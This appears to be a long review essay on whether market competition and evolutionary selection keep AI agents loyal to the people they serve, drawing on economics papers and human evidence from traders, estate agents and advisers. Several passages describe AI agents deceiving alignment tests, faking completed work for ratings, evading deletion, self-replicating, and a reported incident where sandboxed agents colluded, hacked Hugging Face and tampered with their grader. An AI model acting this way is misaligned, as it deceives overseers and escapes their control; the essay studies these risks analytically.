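Agents can gain power through rents while still doing useful work for their principals. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems that seek influence gradually accumulate it. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this would require far larger rents than economists find among human agents. Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough, because people could keep getting richer while the share of wealth AI systems control grew faster.

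Standard models can't settle this dispute, because they predict the size of rents but not what agents will do with them. They also usually assume that the principal is at least as capable as the agent, knows every action the agent could take and can rely on courts to enforce the contract. These assumptions may all fail for very capable AI agents. For now, most agents are not paid, so any rent goes to the developer unless the agent controls its own account.

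A principal can reduce rents by letting several similar agents compete for a job, and AI agents are easy to copy, so there should be plenty of competitors. But lower rents conflict with the reputation condition. If users notice only 5% of betrayals in the earlier example, the developer must earn a profit of at least 4.44 per period to stay honest, which is more than twice what it gains by cheating. If users save money by bargaining that profit away, they remove the developer's reason to serve them honestly. Better detection avoids this conflict, because a profit of 0.44 is enough when users notice 50% of betrayals.

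### Competition between disloyal providers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that users can sometimes get almost everything a loyal agent would give them even if no such agent exists. In their model, several providers have information that the user lacks, and each has its own preferences about what the user does. Each provider commits, for example by releasing a trained model, to a conversation rule, which fixes how its agent responds to anything the user might say. It picks the rule that best serves its preferences, given the other providers' rules. The user studies the rules, decides how to question the agents and then acts on what they reveal.

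The user's goals have to lie close to a weighted mix of the providers' goals. If $u(a,y)$ is the user's payoff from action $a$ when the state of the world is $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ is provider $i$'s payoff, there must be weights $w_i$, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant $c$ such that for every action and state

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

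Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models that drug companies own. Suppose three companies each sell one drug, and the doctor will prescribe one of the three. Each company values the patient's health as the doctor does but adds 0.3 if the doctor chooses its drug. Averaged over the companies, the extra is 0.1 whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the constant $c$ cancels it and $\varepsilon$ is zero, even though every company is biased.

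With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the user then gets at most $2\varepsilon$ less than a perfectly loyal provider would deliver in every Nash equilibrium. Suppose the shortfall were larger. Any provider could switch to the rule that a loyal provider would use, and the user would choose it and gain more than $2\varepsilon$. The result would be the same whichever provider switched. Since the weighted mix of the providers' payoffs stays within $\varepsilon$ of the user's, apart from the constant, the mix would rise too. At least one provider would therefore gain by switching, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

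This argument holds without further conditions if the user tries every agent and then signs up with the best one. If the user instead talks to all of them before each decision, the argument also requires that a loyal provider could have led the user to the best action.

Consulting several biased agents is not enough. Their providers must also respond to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the lawyers' goals add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer acts as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent, so the judge acquits half of the guilty. A prosecutor who knew the defence lawyer's strategy would have a reason to reveal more.

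### Errors that every provider shares

Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition could also hold if every developer tries to build a loyal agent and errs in a different direction. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, a simple average of enough agents will be close to the user's goals. But with ten possible actions and ten states of the world, their formula requires 415 agents to be 95% sure that the average is within 0.1 of the user's goals everywhere. Fewer may be enough in practice, especially if the average can weight some agents more than others, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

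Adding agents doesn't help if they all share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and all three companies earn a fee worth 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. One patient would be better off by 0.15 without treatment. Without the fee, a company whose drug the doctor wasn't going to prescribe would gain 0.15 by revealing this. With the fee, it would lose 0.05, so all three companies keep quiet. Every weighted mix of their goals includes the same fee. Similarly, if all developers earn more when people use their agents longer, competition gives none of them a reason to tell users to stop.

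Collina and colleagues tested how well a mix can match a user's goals by giving a language model 100 differently worded prompts. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best weighted mix of the resulting scores had about half the squared error of the best single prompt. However, the target scores came from the same language model, so the test could not reveal a bias present in all the model's scores. In a second test, which used average human ratings of films, the best mix reduced the error by more than 70%. A simple average did worse than the best single prompt, which suggests that the improvement did not come only from errors cancelling out. In simulations with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second provider helped considerably.

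### What users would have to see

The theorem assumes that users know each provider's conversation rule and can work out how well it would serve them. Collina and colleagues suggest that people learn this indirectly, from how a product has responded to them and others in the past. That may work for film recommendations, where users find out whether they liked the film. It is much harder for contract reviews, where users may never learn which answers were right. A developer can also change a system prompt overnight, which makes past experience less useful.

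Rauba and colleagues list several things that a principal usually can't observe, including everything the agent has read, what its weights compute and the reasoning behind its answers. An agent may also have produced its explanation of a decision afterwards. Stocker and Lehr add that users may not know whom the agent serves. They use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers who influence an agent without the user's knowledge. A user who doesn't suspect a shadow principal has no reason to look for a better agent.

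Users can do better by choosing agents that are easier to compare. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them to many websites from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. The platform's agent may have better data and tools, but it may also steer users towards what the platform wants to sell and ignore offers elsewhere. A portable agent can compare platforms if they give it access. Shahidi and colleagues also expect people to use their current agents to interview and test new ones. Testing would then take little effort, although the current agent's developer could lose a customer if the new one proved better.

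Even well-informed customers may choose agents that are bad for everyone else. Collina and colleagues model a single user, but Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to a buyer can depend on which agents other buyers have. For example, a developer could sell pricing agents to competing shops. If the agents all kept prices high, each shop could earn more and would have good reason to keep buying them.

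## Evolutionary arguments about AI agents

Customers can choose only among the agents that exist, and each new generation of agents descends from earlier ones that did well. Several biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have used evolutionary theory to predict how this process will shape AI agents. The most influential prediction is that competition will make them selfish, whatever their developers intend.

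### The case for selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks made this prediction in 2023, in the paper that started the current debate. In a set of lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) condensed the argument into three steps:

1. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
3. Future AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish, and people will lose control over them.

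Behaviour is "selfish" here if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, and the mother then mates again sooner. Genes for killing cubs spread this way without any lion intending to spread them. For an AI agent, the information would be its weights or its prompt.

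Hendrycks notes that evolution sometimes produces altruism, mainly towards relatives or towards others who can return the favour. But very capable AI systems would not be related to people and might gain little from human help, so he expects neither kind of altruism to protect us.

The second premise depends on Lewontin's conditions for selection, which AI development meets, and on the claim that companies will drop checks on their AI's work. A company that checks everything is slower than a rival that doesn't, and if months pass without an error, the checks start to look like a waste of money. Hendrycks expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI in this way, until they have little say in which AI systems spread.

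Hendrycks also expects competition to favour agents with weaker rules. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit crimes that are profitable and hard to detect.

This last argument is about how agents treat third parties, because the second agent may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also covers much loyal behavior. An agent that does a bookkeeper's job for less money spreads at the bookkeeper's expense, but it may serve its owner perfectly. To conclude that agents that are selfish in this sense will be disloyal, we also need a reason why agents that cheat their own principals would spread faster than agents that don't.

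### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The second premise is plausible if the term covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including one in which people do the selecting. But the first premise is true only of blind selection, which no one guides.

Dog breeding meets all three conditions, because dogs vary, inherit their temperaments, and differ in how many puppies they have. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, because owners often kill dogs that attack people or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think that AI development is more like dog breeding than like life in the wild. GPT-5 came from decisions by OpenAI's staff about what to build, test and release, not from GPT-4 copying itself and competing for territory.

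The usual test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. A shopping agent that steers its users' purchases is fully domesticated as long as a company decides how many copies to run.

But domestication doesn't make an animal or an agent safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. The breeder may also be someone other than the person the agent works for. A developer that keeps whichever shopping agents bring in the most commission is breeding them to serve itself. The domestication argument is therefore a reason to expect agents to obey whoever controls their copying, which benefits users only if that person has to please them.

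Boudry and Friederich argue that even a ruthless market need not force developers to breed dangerous agents, citing two industries that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. Boudry and Friederich credit these improvements to customers' preferences, regulation and liability laws.

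Neither industry can easily hide a disaster, though, whereas a user may never learn that an AI agent read only half of a contract. Aviation's record is therefore good evidence about AI failures that make the news, but much weaker evidence about those that go unnoticed. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate than reactors, because it has many more uses and engineers don't understand its inner workings, but they deny that these difficulties would favour selfishness.

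Evolutionary arguments also apply to AI systems that design their own successors. Such a system would choose the next generation's traits deliberately, as a dog breeder does. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) treats this process as a form of evolution, in which traits spread according to how well earlier AIs design and propagate their descendants. Deliberate selection is little reassurance here, because an AI makes the choices, and its successors will suit people only if its own aims do.

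### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the warning in the journal *PNAS*. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolve there without anyone telling the programs to exploit each other, and then other parasites evolve that live off the first ones.

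This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Both sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous but disagree about how near it is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of a commentary he published in *PNAS*, Boudry discusses the trio's most advanced example, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. The trio see it as moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry argues that it is still a breeding programme, because people chose the coding tests that decide which agents have offspring.

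A second dispute is about whether selection by many different people still resembles animal breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and the trio think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, and a platform may then select for engagement. Boudry replies that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either, and that thousands of breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single type of AI, selfish or otherwise.

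That reply works if tastes differ. Dog owners want different things from a sheepdog and a lapdog, but nearly every company that runs a shopping agent wants more revenue from it. If steering shoppers raises revenue everywhere, these companies will all select for it independently, even without an ecosystem.

The trio's main objection to the comparison with dogs is that farmers select for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect whether they can control the animal, whereas developers select for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs have surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent with a web browser, a payment account and the ability to write code has many more ways to affect who controls it. Chess programs are therefore weak evidence about such agents.

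If agents started to spread without supervision, efforts to remove them would select for the ones hardest to find, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million runaway copies and one in 10,000 can evade detection. A sweep that deletes all the others leaves 100. If these double every day, there will be a million again within two weeks, and the same sweep will catch none of them. Boudry accepts this but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe.

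*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. It acknowledges that these abilities did not evolve. For selection to change such agents much, they would also have to pass on variations and keep finding somewhere to run for many generations.

### Failures that a breeder cannot see

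Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding itself can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, developers can judge them only by their behaviour, or "phenotype", and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Arithmetic supports these arguments. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the agent then handles a million tasks for customers, it will fail about 100 times. If the faulty agent is also slightly faster, for example because it skips a safety check, a developer that missed the fault will prefer it to a safe version.

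Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, choosing animals for thousands of years by their appearance and behaviour while knowing nothing about genes. His earlier paper with Friederich mentions that this could go wrong, since potato breeders sometimes reactivated a dormant gene and produced poisonous potatoes. Breeders could discover and discard a bad crop, but a developer has less time to react if it sends the same faulty agent to millions of users on the same day.

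The problem is worse if the test itself is faulty. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) models populations of AI systems whose beliefs vary in how well they score on an alignment test and how much good they actually do. Even when the breeder fully controls reproduction, repeated rounds of testing and selection can make deceptive beliefs, which score well but do harm, universal in the population.

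Boudry and Friederich consider a version of this objection in which a selfish AI works out what its developers want and pretends to be docile. They reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They argue that natural selection could cause this selfishness only if deceptive systems became a little more selfish in each of many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry adds that a language model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

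Deception can sometimes lead to more copies of a model. For example, this happens if a developer keeps whichever version gets the highest ratings, and users give high ratings to confident reports of work that the agent never did. The model doesn't need a desire to survive, only a tendency that raters reward by mistake and that later versions can inherit.

When developers select AI agents as a breeder selects animals, the agents may target the measurements used to choose among them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task, each in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that much of the activity was aimed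 at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents. They also found that some agents refused or held back. Brennan and colleagues caution that none of this establishes how the agents acquired their behaviour, so the incident is evidence that agents may attack their tests but doesn't show that selection taught them to.

### Turning the warning into rules

Both sides of the *PNAS* exchange would ban the release of self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how much more to do. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulation to guard against the worst outcomes experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can itself cause deaths, as when several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots that was smaller than the risk from the disease. Müller and colleagues also want people to keep complete, centralised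 control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutions they belong to. Such control would be hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can make more copies.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can measure it. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for five properties:

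- It can create new instances of itself without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something introduces variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Some pressure selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, engagement or income.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented servers.

Dogariu and Pouwelse's self-replicating servers contain no AI, but they would have all five if they ran outside simulation. A typical shopping agent has the last four but lacks the first, because only a company can start new copies. Ranking the two systems by model intelligence would therefore put them in the wrong order.

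Rana and Singh would also require developers to keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories and model versions each agent descends from. If an agent were found to be steering purchases, the records would help investigators find related agents. Their proposed release rules ban practices such as unsupervised self-deployment and require safeguards such as sandboxed execution, independent logging and shutdown tests. None of the rules sets a measurable limit, so they leave open how much variation or selection would be too much in a system that people still partly control.

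### Whether loyal agents can keep up

People could lose influence to AI even if no agent became selfish. *Instrumental succession* (2026), subtitled "the gradual transfer of agency to AI", criticises the common assumption that advanced AI will behave like an evolved organism. Suppose one company's staff take a day to approve each purchase its agent makes, while a rival's agent buys immediately. If speed wins contracts, the first company will have to stop checking or lose business. Both agents may stay loyal, but the people they work for end up making fewer of the decisions.

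Loyal agents might still protect their principals' interests if they can compete as well as selfish ones. In 2019, Paul Christiano described the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that a group of people could match any strategy a selfish AI with similar resources could use to gain influence over the long-run future. Suppose a selfish AI owns 1% of the world's resources and people own the rest. People could form 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and an equally capable loyal agent that copies the AI's strategy. By symmetry, each group should do as well as the AI, so people should keep about 99%.

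The assumption fails if one side can use strategies that the other can't. Christiano discussed the example of human fragility, since an AI might survive a war or a poisoned environment that would kill its human rivals. People also need agents that really are loyal and as capable as the selfish AI, and building them may be the hardest part.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised a related worry: values that lead people to spend resources on anything except growth may lose to values that don't. For example, suppose an AI starts with 1% of all wealth and people own the rest. Everyone earns the same return, but people spend 2% of their wealth each period on things they enjoy, while the AI reinvests everything. The AI will own half of all wealth after about 227 periods, or about 19 years if a period is a month.

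People could copy the AI here too by saving everything now and spending it once the race is over. But if the race never ends, they can keep their share only by postponing every pleasure forever, which defeats the purpose of having it. They also can't save everything, because they need food. However, people who own 99% of everything need not rely on outgrowing a rival, because they can tax it, refuse to trade with it or switch it off. Carlsmith's worry is therefore most serious where selection by wealth operates and nobody can intervene.

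### A lineage that divides its copies

Brennan and colleagues describe more precisely what selection rewards when an agent's task conflicts with a rule of conduct. Suppose a purchasing agent can lie to a supplier to get a better price (the task action) or tell the truth (the conduct action). The environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. Within a generation, every copy of the agent faces the same conditions. Copies that take the rewarded action each leave a fixed number of copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

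As with Kuhle's firms, the Kelly rule applies to numbers of copies, so the lineage grows fastest when 80% of them take the task action. If a different fraction $f$ take it, the lineage loses growth equal to the relative entropy between the rewards and the split:

$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{f} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{1-f}$$

For a lineage that splits 95 to 5, the loss is $0.8\log(0.8/0.95) + 0.2\log(0.2/0.05)$, or about 0.14 per generation. After a typical generation, the lineage is about 13% smaller than it would have been with the best split, and the losses compound. In the table, each lineage starts with 1,000 copies, and each successful copy is assumed to leave two copies.

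| Share taking the task action | Chance that one copy succeeds | Copies after 40 task and 10 conduct generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 68% | about 15 million |
| 95% | 77% | about 14,000 |
| 100% | 80% | none |

The lineage that always does the task is certain to die out, because it disappears in the first conduct generation. But a developer that tests agents one at a time and keeps those with the highest success rate will choose this lineage, because each of its copies has the best chance of success.

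However, the winning lineage's copies lie to suppliers 80% of the time, because lying is advantageous that often. Brennan and colleagues stress that selection matches behavior to whatever the environment rewards, so it produces good conduct only if the environment rewards good conduct. If people never reward the task action, a lineage does best when none of its copies take it.

### Fixed weights, experience and prohibitions

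An agent's designers usually don't know these reward frequencies in advance. Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of settling the conflict. The first, always doing the task, works perfectly in a training environment that rewards only completed tasks, but fails as soon as conduct also affects the reward.

Another is to give the task and the rule fixed weights and choose between them by their weighted values. Suppose the rule against lying has a value of 5, a deal has a value of $v$, and both have a weight of one. If the agent lies with probability $1/(1+e^{5-v})$, it lies about 5% of the time when $v$ is 2 and more than 99% of the time when $v$ is 10. As long as the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough deal will outweigh the rule, even in situations where people never reward lying.

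The third kind of agent learns from experience by counting how often each action has been rewarded in each situation. With enough experience, how often it chooses each action approaches how often that action is rewarded, and it reaches the best possible long-run growth. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when people supply the rewards.

Later training can undo learned honesty. Suppose an agent starts with one imaginary success for each action and then has 100 experiences in which people reward only honesty. It now lies about 1% of the time. If its developer moves it to a training environment that rewards only completed deals, it will lie about 10% of the time after ten rounds and half the time after 100. An agent with 1,000 experiences of rewarded honesty would need 1,000 such rounds to reach half, but it would already lie 9% of the time after 100. If the first agent remembered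 only its last 100 experiences, it would lie almost always after 100 rounds, because it would have forgotten every experience in which honesty was rewarded.

Even a 1% chance of lying in each deal may be too high if one lie can end the deployment, because over 100 deals it gives a 63% chance of at least one lie. An absolute prohibition avoids this risk, and later training can't weaken it, but the agent also can't unlearn it if it turns out to be mistaken. Brennan and colleagues therefore favour different approaches for different rules, depending on how bad a violation would be and how sure the designers are of the rule.

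### What the 80–20 result depends on

Brennan and colleagues note that the best split can change without shared outcomes, all-or-nothing reproduction or exact population shares. Each of these conditions makes a large difference.

If every copy faced its own conditions, bad luck could not affect all of them at once. If each success produced two copies, a large lineage that always did the task would grow by 60% per generation, compared with 36% for one that split 80 to 20. Lying to suppliers whenever it helped would then be the winning strategy.

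Always doing the task also becomes the best policy if failure is mild. In the example, this happens once copies that make the wrong choice leave at least a quarter as many successors as copies that make the right one. A purchasing agent that loses a few suppliers after a lie, or whose owner pays a small fine, easily exceeds that threshold. The model fits much better when a scandal leads a developer to withdraw an AI system everywhere, since this affects every copy and leaves no successors, although the developer could still restore the old weights later.

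Small populations can also fail to achieve the best split. If five copies each choose the task action with 80% probability, there is a 33% chance that all five choose it, and a conduct generation would then wipe them out. A company that runs only a few copies would have to assign the actions instead of letting each copy choose at random.

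## Evidence from human traders, firms and advisers

People have competed as traders, managers and advisers for far longer than AI agents have, and in a few markets the records cover almost everyone who took part. Economists have used these records, along with laboratory experiments, to test whether competition removes inaccurate traders and disloyal advisers.

### Day traders who lose and carry on

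One of the fullest records of traders comes from Taiwan. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014) analysed every transaction on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006, using data that identified each trader by a code. They concentrated on day traders, who buy and sell the same share on the same day and so are almost certainly speculating rather than saving for the long term.

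About 450,000 people day traded in an average year, and 277,000 of them traded more than about $20,000 worth of shares. Roughly one in five of these heavier traders made money after commissions and tax. To separate skill from luck, Barber and colleagues ranked traders by their results in one year and followed them through the next. Only about the top 4,000, fewer than 1% of all day traders, reliably earned profits after costs in the following year. The best 500 made 0.38% a day on their trades, while traders with a history of losses lost 0.29% a day.

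Some traders therefore have lasting skill, but a profitable year is poor evidence of it. About 55,000 of the heavier traders made money each year, nearly fourteen times the number whose results predicted future profits. An investor who copied a randomly chosen winner would usually have copied someone who was lucky rather than skilled, as in the five-round contest between gamblers and Kelly bettors.

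Barber, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Fast or Slow*, used the same records to find out whether losing traders quit, and found that many do. Among people who had day traded on at least ten days, 44% were still day trading a year later, 24% after two years and 15% after three. Traders who had lost almost 0.9% a day were 72% more likely to quit in a given month than those who had roughly broken even.

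Once people had some experience, their results made very little difference to whether they kept day trading. Among traders with at least 50 days of day trading, 96.4% of the profitable ones and 95.3% of the unprofitable ones day traded again within the next year. In an average month, only 9% of people who had day traded on 400 or more days had made money over their careers.

Some economists have argued that day trading is a sensible way for people to find out whether they have talent. Barber and colleagues disagree, because the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. Suppose 100 people start each year. Five have talent, earn £1,000 a year and stay for ten years, while the other 95 lose £1,000 and quit after a year. The talented five make £50,000 in total and the rest lose £95,000, so a newcomer who doesn't know which group they belong to can expect to lose £450. If this pattern held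 steady, day traders as a group would also lose money every year. Day traders in Taiwan did lose money as a group in each of the 15 years studied. They lost 0.07% a day before costs and 0.24% after costs, so commissions and tax made up about 70% of the loss.

Wealth therefore moved away from inaccurate traders, as the market selection hypothesis predicts, although much of it went to brokers and the government rather than to better forecasters. But the losers didn't disappear, and day trading stayed at around 20% of all trading volume from 1995 to 2006. New people kept arriving, and those who lost could probably top up their accounts from their wages, the kind of outside money that Friedman thought a failing business would need to survive. Many people also seem to have been trading partly for fun, since stock trading fell by about a quarter when Taiwan introduced a national lottery.

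These results don't refute the theory that noise traders can prosper, which says that overconfident traders do well because they hold more of a risky asset that pays well on average. Day traders hold shares for only a few hours, so they take a lot of risk but earn little of the reward for it, and they pay a tax on every sale.

### People who hoard in order to survive

According to Dutta and Radner, an owner who maximises the value of payouts is certain to go bankrupt eventually. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, Oprea (2014) tested whether people accept eventual bankruptcy in order to maximise that value. Laboratory subjects managed a cash reserve that fluctuated randomly and almost continuously, and decided when to withdraw money from it. Withdrawing more left them with less money to protect them from bankruptcy.

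In some versions of the task, the policy with the highest expected earnings also gave a high chance of survival, and subjects moved decisively towards it. In others, the most profitable policy made bankruptcy likely, and subjects persistently kept too much cash in reserve, apparently to stay in business longer.

The business in the section on owners lasts six and a half years on average when its impatient owner follows the best policy and pays out everything above £36,000. If the owner leaves the money in until the reserve reaches £60,000, the average life rises to about 30 years, but the payouts are worth about 17% less to the owner because they arrive later. Oprea's subjects also erred by leaving too much money in.

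In an online supplement to the paper, Oprea shows that ordinary caution can't explain this, because the hoarders' earnings varied more than they would have under the most profitable policy. Cash in the reserve is still at risk, so a subject who waits to withdraw it may end up with nothing. Someone who disliked uncertain earnings would have taken more money out. Oprea concludes that many people have a bias towards survival itself. Changing the feedback, the parameters and the framing of the task didn't remove it.

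The experiment measured the bias but not its effect in a market, because subjects didn't compete for capital or customers. In a market where nobody removes hoarders, they would outlast people who follow the most profitable policy, so the oldest businesses would tend to have owners who kept too much back. The subjects were also managing money for themselves. A hired manager with the same bias would reduce the owner's profit, and might sincerely believe the owner wanted to keep the business alive.

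### Which firms survive

Alchian and Friedman thought that profits decide which firms survive. Economists often test this by checking whether more productive firms last longer, but most data sets record a firm's revenue and not how many goods it made. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) avoids this problem by using data on both quantities and prices for American manufacturers of simple products, such as concrete and sugar.

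Ranking firms by revenue can give the opposite order from ranking them by efficiency. Suppose one bakery makes 2.2 loaves from £1 of inputs and sells them for 60p each, while another makes 2 loaves and sells them for 70p each. The first bakery is more efficient, but it takes in £1.32 and the second takes in £1.40. A researcher who looked only at revenue would call the second bakery more productive. If it then outlasted the first, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the market had selected for efficiency.

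Foster and colleagues found that efficient producers tend to charge less. Efficiency and strong demand both help a firm survive, but efficiency lowers its price while strong demand raises it, so studies based on revenue had understated the effects of both. Differences in demand affected survival more than differences in efficiency did. New firms also charged less than established ones, which made them look less productive than they were.

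A firm can therefore survive because customers prefer it or have trouble leaving it, even if a rival makes the same thing with fewer resources. A concrete plant may be in demand just because it is close to a building site. An AI agent could be in demand because it gives better advice or because it comes installed on every new phone. Revenue per pound spent on computing doesn't distinguish between these two reasons, and a shopping agent's commissions would raise it too.

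Competition may also affect how hard managers work for their owners. In a 2010 paper, Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller studied 30 laws that American states had passed to make hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers from one way of losing their jobs. Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever they did business, so Giroud and Mueller could compare protected and unprotected firms in similar conditions. Where competition was weak, protected firms became less profitable, and their wages, overheads and input costs rose. In competitive industries the laws had no significant effect. The managers seem to have been more interested in avoiding effort than in expanding their firms, and competition made effort harder to avoid.

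Later work casts doubt on this finding. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry reported in 2018 that the conclusions of nine earlier studies of antitakeover laws changed substantially when they accounted for companies' other takeover defences and important court decisions. Even if the finding holds, it concerns a kind of disloyalty that raises a firm's costs. A competitor can undercut a firm whose managers overspend, whether or not customers know what the managers did.

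### Estate agents selling their own homes

An estate agent who persuades a client to accept a low offer saves themselves work but costs the client money. Suppose the agent personally keeps 1.5% of the price. Holding out for an extra £11,100 on a £300,000 house would earn the agent only £167 for another week or more of viewings and phone calls. An agent selling their own house has a much stronger reason to wait.

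Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, looked for disloyalty among real estate agents by comparing sales of the agents' own homes with sales of their clients' homes. They used data on almost 100,000 home sales around Chicago, about 3,000 of which were of agents' own homes. After adjusting for each house's observable features, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market nine and a half days longer. The gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients.

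But agents might simply own nicer houses, or tidy them up better before a sale. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, tested this explanation in Atlanta and Phoenix. A standard analysis gave them the usual premium of 3 to 4%. They then added data on the wording of each listing's description, using about 600 words and phrases per city that an algorithm had picked because they helped predict the price or whether an agent owned the house. Levitt and Syverson had used a fixed list of 61. Agents' own listings were more likely to mention features such as fresh paint and new appliances. With the descriptions included, the premium fell to 1.7% in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta.

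Liu and colleagues conclude that agents don't necessarily exploit their clients. Their simulations suggest that the method would have detected a premium large enough to matter. However, the description is awkward to control for because the agent writes it. An agent who repaints their own kitchen but doesn't advise clients to repaint theirs has served the clients less well, but this would appear in the adjusted figures as a difference between houses. Similarly, buyers may offer less if the description says the seller is "highly motivated". If agents write this more often about their clients than about themselves, controlling for the description removes part of the disloyalty from the estimate.

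The original estimate of 3.7% for the cost of disloyalty is therefore probably too high, and the adjusted figures may be too low. The reanalysis concerns prices, so it doesn't show whether agents hurry their clients' sales.

A more recent estimate concerns a sharper conflict of interest, in which one estate agent acts for both the buyer and the seller. Garza (2026), in *Zillow Claims Off-Market Sellers Lost Over $1.3 Billion*, reports that Zillow, the American property website, analysed more than 15 million transactions and estimated that sellers lost a combined $1.49 billion from this arrangement between 2023 and 2025. The loss would have fallen entirely on sellers who shared an agent with the buyer, though it averages less than $100 across all the transactions. Zillow's business depends on sellers advertising openly, so it has an interest in the debate, and homes sold through a shared agent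 may also differ from others in ways that affect their price.

### Advisers who lose one job and find another

Economists have to infer estate agents' disloyalty from prices, but financial advisers in the United States have public disciplinary records, which list settled complaints, regulatory penalties and criminal cases. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) combined these records with the job histories of all 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015.

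About 7% of advisers had misconduct on their record, and the median settlement with a customer was $40,000. Of advisers with a record, 38% had more than one offence, far more than the 6.6% that Egan and colleagues would expect if misconduct were random. An adviser with new misconduct on record in one year had an 11% chance of a further offence in the next, compared with about 0.6% for advisers in general. By contrast, more than half of American doctors have faced a malpractice claim by late in their careers, which suggests that those claims are closer to bad luck.

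Employers reacted strongly to misconduct, but the industry as a whole reacted much less:

| In the following year | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Left their firm | 48% | 19% |
| Found another job in the industry, among those who left | 44% | 52% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Of 1,000 advisers who committed misconduct, about 520 would still be at the same firm a year later and another 210 at a different one. The data don't separate dismissals from resignations, but advisers with new misconduct were about 30 percentage points more likely to leave than colleagues at the same firm in the same county. Those who found new work took an average pay cut of about 10%. They tended to join firms that employed more advisers with misconduct records and were less likely to dismiss people for new offences.

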